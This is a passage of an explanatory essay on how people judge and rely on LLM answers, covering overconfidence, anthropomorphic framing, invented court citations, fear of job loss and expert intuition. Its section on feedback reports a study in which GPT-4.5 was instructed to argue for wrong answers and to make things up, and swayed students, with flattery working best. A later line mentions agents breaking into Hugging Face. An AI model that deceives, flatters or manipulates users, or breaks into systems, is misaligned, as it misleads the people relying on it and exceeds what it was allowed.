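| Checks the 20 most doubtful answers, which include 8 of the 10 errors | 98 | 3 hours 20 minutes |

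Checking the 20 doubtful answers takes as long as checking 20 random ones but removes four times as many errors. To do this, the user needs to know which answers are doubtful, as well as how accurate the assistant is on average. If she gave every answer a 90% chance of being right, she would be correct overall but wouldn't know which 20 to check.

How much to check also depends on the stakes. If *p* is the chance that an answer is right, *L* the cost of acting on a wrong answer and *c* the cost of checking, then checking is worthwhile when

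$$(1-p)L>c$$

If a mistake would waste an hour of her time, she should spend ten minutes checking any answer with less than an 83% chance of being right. For the woman on warfarin, a mistake could mean a week in hospital, or about 10,000 minutes. Ten minutes on the phone to the pharmacist is worth it even if the assistant is 99% likely to be right.

### Telling good answers from bad ones

People are poor at picking out a language model's doubtful answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 301 Americans read a model's answers with explanations and judged how likely each answer was to be right. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so they had to go by the text. The researchers also recorded the probabilities the model assigned to its answers, which users don't normally see.

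To compare the two, they calculated how often a right answer got a higher rating than a wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. The models' own probabilities scored 75–78%, and people who read ordinary explanations scored about 59–60%. In the example above, checking 20 answers at random would catch two of the ten errors on average. If the ratings roughly follow bell curves, checking the 20 lowest-rated answers would catch about three with ratings as good as the participants' and about five with the models' probabilities.

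Participants also overestimated how often the models answered multiple-choice questions correctly. This result is harder to apply to ordinary use. The researchers had chosen questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50–55% of them right. People used to more accurate answers would look overconfident in such a test even if their trust was appropriate for everyday questions.

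Longer explanations made participants more confident without making them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An opening such as "I am not sure" made them less confident. When the researchers selected the cases where this wording matched the model's own probability, participants' estimates were closer to the truth. Their answers to the questions didn't improve, probably because someone who recognises a doubtful answer may still not know a better one.

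The models in that study are old, but newer ones are still overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. The gap widened as questions got harder, so a model's stated confidence is less reliable on hard questions, where users need it most.

A more accurate model isn't always more honest about its doubts either. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

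$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Here $o_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. A model that is right 80% of the time but always gives a confidence of 100% scores 0.20. One that is right 75% of the time and always gives a confidence of 75% scores slightly better, at about 0.19. In the test, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models weren't always better calibrated than older ones. Two models beat the human tester.

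### Machines, tools and companions

All of this happens without anyone describing the model as magical or human. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised experiments on what such descriptions add.

In November 2024, the researchers assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos or none. Each video lasted under five minutes, and all three had the same narrator, introduction and account of how LLMs learn from data. They differed in one part, which was modelled on Dennett's three stances. One video presented LLMs as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools and explained what they are good for, and the third presented them as companions with intentions. Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7,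 how far LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or feeling tired.

The table shows how people who saw the companion video compared with others. Its last row comes from the second study.

| Measure | Companion video | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacities, such as knowing things | 5.00 | 4.47 in the other groups |
| Emotional capacities, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 in the other groups |
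| Bodily capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 in the other groups (no reliable difference) |
| Human-likeness | 2.62 | 2.15 in the other groups |
| Trust in what LLMs produce | 4.31 | 4.77 after the tool video |
| Agreement with an LLM's answers | 76.6% | 74.4–75.8% in the other groups (no reliable difference) |

The companion video raised people's ratings of LLMs' mental capacities by about half a point on the cognitive and emotional scales. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned. But people who saw the companion video said they trusted LLMs less than people who saw the tool video did, with the remaining groups in between. This is the opposite of what critics of human-like language would expect, at least for stated trust.

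What people say about trust may differ from what they do, so the second study, in August 2025, measured reliance. Its 604 participants watched the same videos or none, then answered eight difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether it is possible to scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. An assistant called Theta, whose answers the researchers had prepared with GPT-4o, answered each question and explained its answer. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones contradicted themselves, for example by saying that people could dive at Port Royal and then that the government had banned diving there.

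Participants agreed with Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen. They agreed with 71% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the researchers suspect that some participants already held the mistaken beliefs. Contradictions had a much larger effect, lowering agreement from 85% for consistent answers to 62% for inconsistent ones.

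The machine video made one difference, in how people responded to a contradiction. Among those who had seen it, a contradiction lowered agreement further, from 87% to 57%. It reduced their odds of agreeing by an additional 44% compared with people who had seen no video (*p* = 0.004). Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of LLMs as machines may help people stay vigilant.

That is plausible, but the experiment couldn't show that this vigilance makes people more accurate. Theta's inconsistent answers were right as often as its consistent ones, so rejecting more of them would not generally lead to more right answers. Participants were about 45% accurate in both cases, slightly worse than a coin toss. Outside the laboratory, a contradiction is probably a sign of error, in which case the extra suspicion would help.

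The study found no overall effect on reliance, but it could have missed a small one. People who credited LLMs with more cognitive capacities agreed with Theta more often, with each extra point on the scale associated with about 18% higher odds of agreement. The companion video raised cognitive ratings by about half a point. If the link is entirely causal, that would lift agreement from 75% to roughly 76.5%, a change the study was too small to detect. The result is evidence against a large effect from one short video, but years of advertising might add up to more.

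Using the system weakened the description's effect. Companion viewers who answered the questions with Theta before rating LLMs gave them 5.4 for cognitive capacities, compared with 5.8 for those who rated first. Theta was an unusually bad assistant, and a good one might have had the opposite effect.

### Less magical but more capable

None of the three videos presented LLMs as magic. The best evidence on that view comes from *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025). The researchers asked 36 executives at a European insurer whether to aim AI products at customers who know more about AI or at those who know less. All 36 chose those who know more, but the researchers found in seven studies that people who know less are generally more receptive to AI.

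One study compared 27 countries using an existing index of AI skills. The others gave people multiple-choice tests of what AI is, how it works and where companies use it. The researchers wrote one test of 25 questions themselves and had chatbots write the other, of 17 questions, to cover a published list of skills. They measured receptivity in several ways, including how often people had used AI and whether they would prefer an AI or a human to do a task.

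In a study of 1,006 Americans, each additional right answer on the longer test was associated with a 0.10-point lower preference for AI on a seven-point scale. People who scored lower also agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". The researchers estimated that this sense of magic accounted for 0.01 to 0.03 of the 0.10 points, so other factors must explain most of the link. In another study of 1,000 people, those who scored lower found AI more magical and felt more awe, and together these feelings helped to explain their receptivity to AI. The overall link was much weaker in that study, with test scores explaining only about half a percent of the variation in receptivity.

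In the same study, people who knew more about AI found it less magical but rated it as more capable at seven tasks, including composing a song and driving a car. This result conflicts with what both sides of the dispute tend to assume. Critics of magical language expect awe to make people overrate AI, while those who dislike "it is only an algorithm" expect knowledge of the mechanism to make people underrate it. Tully and colleagues didn't compare the ratings with what AI could actually do, so the ratings can't show which group judged it better.

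The link between low knowledge and receptivity also depends on the task. In the last study, some participants considered tasks that seem to need human traits, such as writing an opinion piece for a news outlet, while others considered tasks from the same fields that don't, such as checking a news outlet's sources. People who knew less were again keener on AI for the first kind of task, but people who knew more were keener on it for the second. People who know more seem to be choosier about where to use AI, which is closer to calibrated trust than either enthusiasm or rejection. But the researchers sorted the tasks by whether they seem to need human traits and didn't test which ones AI did well.

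Careless answering may explain part of the pattern. Someone who clicks at random through an online survey will do badly on a knowledge test and average about 4 on a seven-point scale. If attentive people mostly prefer a human, careless participants will seem both to know less and to favour AI more. The researchers removed many such participants with attention checks, and the comparison of countries used different data, so carelessness is unlikely to explain everything.

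A bigger limitation is that Tully and colleagues measured people's knowledge rather than assigning it at random. They suggest that demystifying AI may reduce its appeal. The videos come closest to testing that suggestion, and the results point the other way. People who watched the machine video felt more positive about LLMs than people who watched nothing (4.98 against 4.48), and were more confident that they could get an LLM to do what they wanted. This doesn't refute the suggestion, because five minutes of explanation is much less than an education, but companies have little reason yet to fear that explaining their products will put customers off.

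The publicity for the research also went beyond its findings. In Stone's press release, *Viewing AI as Magical Sparks Adoption Among Less Tech-Savvy Consumers*, Longoni says that people familiar with AI focus on its technical limitations and ethical challenges. In the paper, however, people who knew more about AI rated it as more ethical as well as more capable.

### Finding out who was right

Feedback changes people's reliance far more than the videos did. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 two-choice questions, half of them about physics, and then discuss five with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. In the first four discussions, the model argued for the right answer every time with one group, half the time with another, and never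 with a third. Students learned the correct answer after each discussion.

In the fifth discussion, the adviser always disagreed with the student on a question the student had been unsure about. Students switched to its answer 95% of the time if it had been right in all four earlier discussions, 80% if it had been right in half of them, and 61% if it had always been wrong. They had learned something from its record, but most still followed an adviser that had misled them every time. Across the groups, students' average confidence on this last question rose from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy fell from 51% to 47%.

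When the researchers repeated the experiment without revealing the correct answers, the advisers' records no longer mattered. Jones and colleagues report that across all four experiments, people with feedback followed a helpful model 67% of the time and an unhelpful one 21%. Without feedback, they followed the helpful model 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%. Because the researchers assigned the advisers at random, the results are good evidence that the advisers caused these differences.

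Ordinary assistants aren't instructed to persuade people, as the students' adviser was, so its persuasion rates may not apply to them. But their users probably also need feedback to recognize bad advice. If the woman on warfarin takes ibuprofen on bad advice and nothing happens, she will think the advice was good, and she could follow many such answers before one of them hurt her.

People may also start with a different level of trust in LLMs than in one another. In the fourth experiment, participants followed an LLM's advice 83% of the time and another participant's advice 65% of the time. Of the tactics studied, flattery was the most strongly associated with success. Some of the LLM's advantage might therefore come from how it writes, regardless of what people believe it is.

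### Invented court cases

Courts give clear feedback. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. He wrote that a fake opinion "is not 'existing law.'" *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that appeals courts have begun quoting this line to other lawyers.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of such cases called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, along with a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The total was about 712 in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*,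 2026). Most cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He credits better models and tools, and doesn't consider it a major problem. Part of the fall may reflect a delay in recording cases. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 from earlier years, but the database held only about 712 at the end of 2025. If Charlotin added over 200 older cases later, the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow too. But legal use of AI has been rising, so even a steady number of invented cases would mean a falling rate per use. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.

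These mistakes are hard to excuse under the rule for checking. Confirming that a case exists takes a minute or two, and filing a fake one can get the lawyer fined and make the client lose, so lawyers should check every citation even if nearly all of them are real.

Other mistakes take longer to find. An assistant may cite a real case for a point it doesn't support, rely on a decision that a higher court has set aside, or concede something the client didn't need to concede. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes made the last two of these mistakes. A lawyer who has learned only to check that cases exist could trust the rest of a brief too much.

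The database can't show whether magical or human-like language led anyone to file these documents, because it records what courts found, not what people believed about LLMs. The much more ordinary belief that a chatbot looks up its answers, which was common in Mishra's data, would be enough to lead someone to file them.

### Trusting too little

People can also lose by rejecting good answers. Suppose someone answering 100 two-choice questions can either guess or use an assistant that is right 90% of the time. If she guesses because she has heard that the assistant is "only autocomplete", she will get about 50 right instead of about 90.

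The experiments provide some evidence of this mistake. When participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right 39% of the time. Theta's users rejected about 29% of its right answers.

The mistake can be dangerous when the good answer is a warning. If the woman on warfarin thinks of the assistant as a longer version of the autocomplete in her text messages, she may ignore its warning and take the ibuprofen. She might also carelessly give an agent the password to her pharmacy account, assuming that autocomplete can't do much with it, though the agents that broke into Hugging Face also produced their commands one token at a time.

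None of these studies tested the phrase "only autocomplete". The closest comparison is the machine video, and people who watched it agreed with Theta about as often as those who watched nothing (75.1% versus 75.8%). Explaining the mechanism didn't make them dismiss the system. But the video explained how LLMs generate text, which is different from telling people there is nothing more to know.

Calling LLMs autocomplete may not convince the people the phrase is meant for. In Commoncog's *A Vaccine for Anthropomorphism of AI*, a blogger describes trying to stop his father from treating ChatGPT and DeepSeek like a god. He argues that the phrase doesn't work because people compare these models with the autocomplete on their phones and can see that the models are far better. He had more success with a story in which words are stars and the model moves arrows between them. He calls the story "useful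 but not accurate", and his evidence that it is useful is that it changed how his father and a few friends used LLMs.

His own essay shows one risk of teaching people fixed limits. He cites his father's request for directions from Taoyuan airport to a flat in Taipei as something ChatGPT "could not possibly get right". An assistant connected to a map service can look up the route, but someone who had learned that chatbots can't give directions would have no reason to ask.

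## Fear of losing work

In August 2026 Gallup asked American workers whether they worried that technology would soon make their jobs obsolete, and 27% said they did, seven percentage points more than a year earlier (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). Gallup's figure for 2017 was 13%, according to *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026), a summary of the poll by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Sputnik also reports that 34% of people aged 18 to 44 were worried, compared with 19% of those aged 45 and over.

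Concern for workers in general is more common. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults in which eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize protecting American workers in its approach to AI.

Some critics think that the way people describe AI feeds the fear. Their argument has three premises:

1. Magical or human-like descriptions make AI look like a replacement for a whole person.
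2. People who see AI that way fear more for their jobs.
3. This fear exceeds what the evidence warrants.

Each premise needs its own evidence. People could be too afraid for reasons unrelated to how the models are described, and the descriptions could frighten people who had good reason to be afraid anyway.

### Whether human words make AI look like a replacement

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*. They gave American adults seven or eight pages of articles about either LLMs or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. Each set of articles came in two versions with the same content but different wording. Where one version stated that nobody fully understands how LLMs "think and make the decisions they do", the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

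Before and after reading, participants said whether AI would match human doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years, whether they would prefer it to human ones, and whether it would replace experts and human contact. The researchers analysed answers from the 815 people who passed a reading test. Across these six questions, the evidence favoured no effect of wording for either technology. The two versions about LLMs seemed to lead to different answers only on whether AI would match teachers, and the evidence for that difference was weak.

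Another 97 of the 815 people read warnings about catastrophic risks from AI. They became much more pessimistic about its effect on society, so one sitting can change some opinions. But their answers about AI replacing people hardly changed. The data were about seven times as probable if there had been no change as if there had been one, so someone who had thought the two equally likely should now be about 88% sure of no change. Opinions about replacement may be too settled for any text to shift in one sitting. If so, the experiment couldn't have detected an effect of wording on them.

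The experiment also tested human-like language, not magical language, since both versions about LLMs described them as a remarkable technology that nobody fully understands. Hou and colleagues warn that years of exposure might have effects that reading a few pages did not.

Making an AI system seem human may be harder than critics suppose. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) describes an experiment in which about 1,250 people each saw one of eight designs for an AI adviser, whose name, picture and writing style were each either human-like or machine-like. The design explained only 1.6% of the variation in how human the adviser seemed, and writing style mattered most. Chen and colleagues' companion video also had only a small effect on how human LLMs seemed. So human-like descriptions can make AI seem slightly more human, but there is little sign that they make it look like a substitute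 for a whole person.

### Whether that belief makes people afraid

None of these experiments asked people about their own jobs. The available surveys suggest that workers worry more about AI changing their work than about losing their status or position to it. In *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption* (2026), about 2,000 employees rated several threats from AI. North Americans gave changes to their work an average of 3.27 and loss of status or position 2.20, and Europeans gave 3.10 and 2.15. Everyone in the survey had a job, so it leaves out the people with most reason to fear losing one.

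Tully and colleagues found that people who knew more about AI rated it as more capable but feared it less. This seems to contradict the premise that believing in AI's ability is enough to frighten people. However, the study measured fear about AI's effect on humanity, and a programmer who has little fear of that can still worry about her salary.

This correlation doesn't show that explaining AI would calm workers down, because people who know about AI differ from others in ways that also affect fear. Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, reports for Gallup that employees who use AI are more likely to already hold good jobs.

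Suppose that 10% of people in secure jobs fear AI and 40% of people in insecure jobs do, whatever they know about it. If 80 of 100 well-informed people have secure jobs, 16 will be afraid. If 40 of 100 poorly informed people have secure jobs, 28 will be afraid. The informed group is much less afraid, although knowledge has no effect on fear in this example. Fear may also keep people poorly informed, since someone who dreads AI has little wish to read about it.

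A few studies have directly tested the effect of explaining AI to people. Chen and colleagues did so with their machine video but didn't ask about jobs. *Learning to Prompt in the Classroom to Understand AI Limits* (2023) describes a pilot class in which about 20 students learned to write prompts and saw where ChatGPT failed. Afterwards they felt less threatened by AI overall, and their average agreement that it causes men to lose work fell from 4.6 to 3.3. Their average rating on whether AI will replace workers in their duties stayed at 3.46. The study had no comparison group, so the calmer answers might have come from spending time with the tool or from students guessing what the teachers hoped to hear.

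The premise may still be true. A researcher could test it by randomly giving workers either a plain explanation of LLMs or one that makes them sound magical, then asking them a month later how likely they think they are to lose their jobs.

### What the employment figures support

Whether the fear is excessive depends heavily on who is afraid. The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month up to June 2026. It sorted occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do or help with, and found no widespread job loss. Since November 2022, employment had risen by about 6% overall and about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

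Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). About half of that gap comes from growth in the other occupations, so it doesn't mean that 19% of young workers in exposed occupations lost their jobs. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap among young workers came mainly from employers hiring fewer of them, and it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks in place of a worker.

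*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that since late 2022 unemployment had risen more in occupations exposed to AI, especially among the young. Workers in these occupations weren't leaving or losing jobs any faster, but they took longer to find new ones. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report which calculates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would suggest. The researchers say the missing workers were never hired, and they name high interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as possible causes other than AI.

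Some economists doubt that AI had much to do with it. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes work by Iscenko and Millet, who found that job advertisements in exposed occupations began falling in 2022 as interest rates rose, before ChatGPT existed. According to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), they also found that advertisements for junior and senior posts in those occupations fell roughly in parallel, which is hard to explain if the technology mainly replaces beginners. Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026) found no jump in American graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Yale's Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment in October.

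These findings conflict less than they seem to. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a hotel isn't unemployed, so she doesn't add to Fairlie and Wu's figure, but she is missing from employment in programming. Interest rates explain well why the decline began, but less well why it continued. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap widened from 15% to 19% between July 2025 and June 2026, long after rates had peaked. But they also report that the gap shrinks when they account for education and is smaller in national surveys, and they don't claim to have shown that AI caused it.

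Few workers say they have lost a job to AI. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3% said this had happened to them since 2023, 6% had taken a job that didn't exist before AI, and 9% credited AI with a promotion.

The gap between this 3% and Gallup's 27% doesn't show that most of the fear is groundless, because Dixon's question misses people whom employers never hired and jobs they never advertised. Worry about the future also needn't match past losses. If 3% of workers lose a job to AI every three and a half years, about 8% will have done so after ten, and people insure their houses against much smaller risks than that. The rate may well change, too, because models have improved so fast.

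An experienced nurse or accountant who expects AI to take her job this year is more afraid than the evidence warrants. A 23-year-old looking for a first job in programming has good reason to worry, even if economists still disagree about how much of the difficulty in finding one is due to AI. Younger people were more worried than older people in Gallup's poll, which is at least the direction the evidence supports.

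### More code than products

Programmers are among the workers most exposed to AI, and two studies from 2026 measured its effect on their output. In June 2025 the technology chief of a software company set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before it goes in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed the company's 802 developers until April 2026, when output had roughly doubled. Developers produced about 12% more when they started using AI, and the gain grew over months of use.

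The extra work piled up at code review. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. He and his colleagues did not measure the value of the added code.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks work closer to the point where it reaches customers. It compares more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with similar developers a year earlier. The table gives its estimates for developers who had adopted all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

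| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

The paper also covers four app marketplaces. More new apps appeared, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not increase.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by bottlenecks. Finished software needs both code and human effort such as reviewing, and a surplus of one is a poor substitute for the other. A simplified version of their model, with equal weights for code *X* and human effort *H*, is

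$$Y=\left(\tfrac12X^{-3}+\tfrac12H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where the power of −3 corresponds to their estimate of how badly the two substitute for each other. If *X* and *H* both start at 1, so does output *Y*. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Multiplying it by 17 raises output by 26%, and an unlimited supply of code would add almost nothing more.

This is good evidence that an AI system which writes code 17 times as fast can't replace 16 out of 17 programmers, but weaker evidence that programmers' jobs are safe. If each developer finishes 30% more software and demand stays the same, a company needs only 1/1.3, or 77%, as many developers. It still needs them all if demand also grows by 30%. The marketplace figures are a little discouraging here, though they leave out software that companies write for their own use.

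Bottlenecks also don't last forever. The company in He and colleagues' study had too few reviewers for its new output, and mostly dealt with this by having software do the reviewing.

### The power loom

Hand-loom weavers in nineteenth-century Britain lost their living to the power loom, even though it was only a machine. Anyone who watched one could see what the parts did, and nobody took it for a person.

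The example is the main objection to reassuring people that "it is only an algorithm", because it shows that a worker can lose her livelihood to something that can't replace a whole person. The loom couldn't choose a pattern, haggle with a merchant or teach an apprentice, but it did one task that employers had been paying weavers to do, and did it more cheaply. Even if cheap cloth created new jobs in the mills, they were little help to a man of fifty who had spent his life at a hand loom.

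A defender of plain description could answer that LLMs, unlike looms, make mistakes that someone has to catch. That may well protect some jobs, but the protection depends on what LLMs can do and what checking them costs, not on their being algorithms. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a normal technology and still expect it to do the kinds of harm that earlier technologies did in capitalist societies, such as increasing inequality.

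### Asking about tasks

Describing AI plainly is more useful for helping workers ask better questions than for comforting them. A worker who thinks of AI as an artificial person will ask "Will it replace me?", which has no useful answer until she is certain to lose or keep her job. If she thinks of it as software that does particular things, she can ask which of her tasks it does well, who has to check the results, and whether her employer would sell more if the work became cheaper.

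OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) takes this approach to 921 occupations. It argues that AI may do many of an occupation's tasks without eliminating the occupation, because customers want to deal with a person, an institution needs somebody to hold accountable, or lower prices bring in more work. The argument is sound, though OpenAI sells the technology and benefits if people find this reassuring.

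The same approach can also produce alarming results. Suppose five copywriters spend 60% of their time drafting, 25% with clients and 15% checking. AI cuts the drafting time by three-quarters and doubles the checking time. The same work now takes 15 + 25 + 30, or 70% of the hours, which is enough for three and a half people. AI can't do any of the five jobs, yet one or two copywriters may lose theirs unless the firm finds 43% more work. A copywriter who asked only whether AI could replace her would miss this. One who did the calculation might offer to take on more of the client work, or ask her manager what the firm plans to do with the time it saves.

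Her list of tasks would need updating often, because a model that can't do something in January may do it by June. The list also won't protect her from an employer who still asks the cruder question. He and colleagues cite a 2025 news report that the chief executive of Shopify, which makes software for online shops, told staff to prove that AI couldn't do a job before they asked to hire anyone. A manager who overestimates AI may leave a post empty that only a person could have filled, and the applicant who would have got it is still out of work.

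## Whether expert intuition can guide the use of opaque systems

A copywriter who wants to know which of her tasks a model does well cannot get the answer from its weights. She could ask a colleague who has used LLMs every day for two years, and the colleague may give good advice without being able to justify it. Some people who dislike the phrase "it is only an algorithm" build an argument on cases like this:

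1. Nobody can work out from a model's inner workings how it will behave on a new task.
2. People who use models for a long time learn what the models do well and where they fail.
3. They cannot write most of this knowledge down as rules.
4. So only expert intuition can guide the use of LLMs.

The argument doesn't depend on LLMs being magical or having minds. Someone could accept Dullien's description of an LLM as a function and still think that people can learn what the function does only by using it. The premise about inner workings is also close to true, though theory sometimes helps. For example, people who knew that models read tokens had reason to expect them to struggle with counting letters.

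Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, comes close to making this argument. He said on a 2024 Stanford Graduate School of Business podcast that nobody knows what AI is good for in your particular job and that there is no secret instruction manual. He advises people to use it for everything and find out, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Co-Intelligence*. In a 2024 blog post, the programmer Simon Willison quotes him as saying that knowing when to use AI is "a form of wisdom, not just technical knowledge."

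Mollick explains his view most fully in *On Working with Wizards*, published on One Useful Thing in September 2025. He had asked GPT-5 Pro to criticise his first major academic paper, which journal reviewers had read closely before publication. In under ten minutes, the model found a small, previously unnoticed mismatch between numbers in two tables. Mollick confirmed the error but couldn't tell how the model had found it. He concludes that people should use AI often enough to "develop instincts" about which tasks it will get right.

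He doesn't say that instinct is the only guide. He checked the model's work in each of his examples, and he co-wrote the Wharton group's first report on prompts, which is a controlled experiment. He could also confirm the error because he had written the paper, but that took expertise in the subject rather than in the model. The pharmacist who advises the woman on warfarin knows a lot about drugs and may never have used a chatbot.

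### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, gave the idea behind the third premise its usual name, tacit knowledge. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". A man can pick out his sister's face in a crowd, but he can't describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same.

Polanyi's other famous example, from *Personal Knowledge* (1958), is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the resulting curve keeps her up. If *θ* is the angle of her lean, *v* her speed and *g* the acceleration due to gravity, the curve she needs has a radius *r* given by

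$$\frac{1}{r}=\frac{g\tan\theta}{v^2}$$

A cyclist travelling at 5 metres per second and leaning 5 degrees turns with a radius of about 29 metres. At half the speed and the same lean, the radius is about 7 metres. Hardly any cyclist knows the formula for this radius, and Polanyi pointed out that learning it wouldn't teach anyone to ride.

He was right about riders, but the example supports the argument about LLMs less than it seems to. A cyclist's inability to state the rule for balancing doesn't show that nobody else can find it. The rule exists, and an engineer could use it to build a bicycle that balances itself.

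Researchers have found such rules by studying experts. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could tell that a premature baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew. Researchers took them through particular cases in detail and identified a range of signs, some missing from the medical literature and a few the opposite of those in adults. One of the researchers and another colleague then confirmed the signs with nurses at a second hospital and turned them into a training programme for beginners.

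Sometimes the written rule works better than the expert it came from. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein also describe, 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The researcher fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements, without using the correct diagnoses, and tested it on new patients. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Kahneman and Klein think the only plausible explanation is that people are inconsistent, while a formula always gives the same result for the same case.

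Experienced users of LLMs may have some knowledge that nobody will ever extract in this way. But the argument holds only if most of their knowledge is like that, and no one can know whether it is without first trying to write it down.

### When intuition deserves trust

Klein admired experts' intuitions for much of his career. He had studied fire commanders, who usually think of a single plan, imagine how it would work out, and carry it out if they see no problem. Kahneman spent much of his career showing that experts' intuitions go wrong. He had interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well, even after statistics showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

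Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition, but in "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" (2009) they agreed that it requires two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must have long practice with quick, clear feedback. Fire commanders and nurses usually meet both conditions. People who pick stocks or forecast distant political events don't, however long they have done it. People can develop skill even when chance affects the results, as good poker players do despite often losing good bets. The randomness of an LLM's output therefore doesn't rule out skill in using it.

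Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by examining their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his hunches kept coming true.

The uses of LLMs differ widely by these standards:

| Use | Are there regularities to learn? | Feedback on the result |
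|---|---|---|
| Short programs with good tests | Mostly | Clear, within minutes |
| Finding court cases | Mostly | Quick, if the lawyer looks each one up |
| Advice about medicines | Partly | Often late or absent |
| Ranking job applicants | Partly | Misleading, since the firm never sees how those it rejected would have done |
| Forecasting politics ten years ahead | Hardly any | Ten years late |

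A programmer could develop skill at judging which short programs a model gets right. A recruiter who has ranked applicants with the same model for just as long may have gained confidence but no skill. Kahneman and Klein call uneven skill within a profession "fractionated expertise" and consider it the rule. They also warn that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound, because people can't tell by introspection where an intuition came from.

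Mollick makes a related point about feedback. He learns that satellite navigation has failed when he reaches a dead end, but he may never discover an error in a model's analysis of his research, and errors become harder to find as the model improves. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, the instincts he recommends should be weakest on the sophisticated work where people would most like to have them.

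### New models and old instincts

What a user has learned about one model may not hold for the next, because the leading AI companies replace their models every few months. Fires, by contrast, behave the same way in 2026 as they did in 1996.

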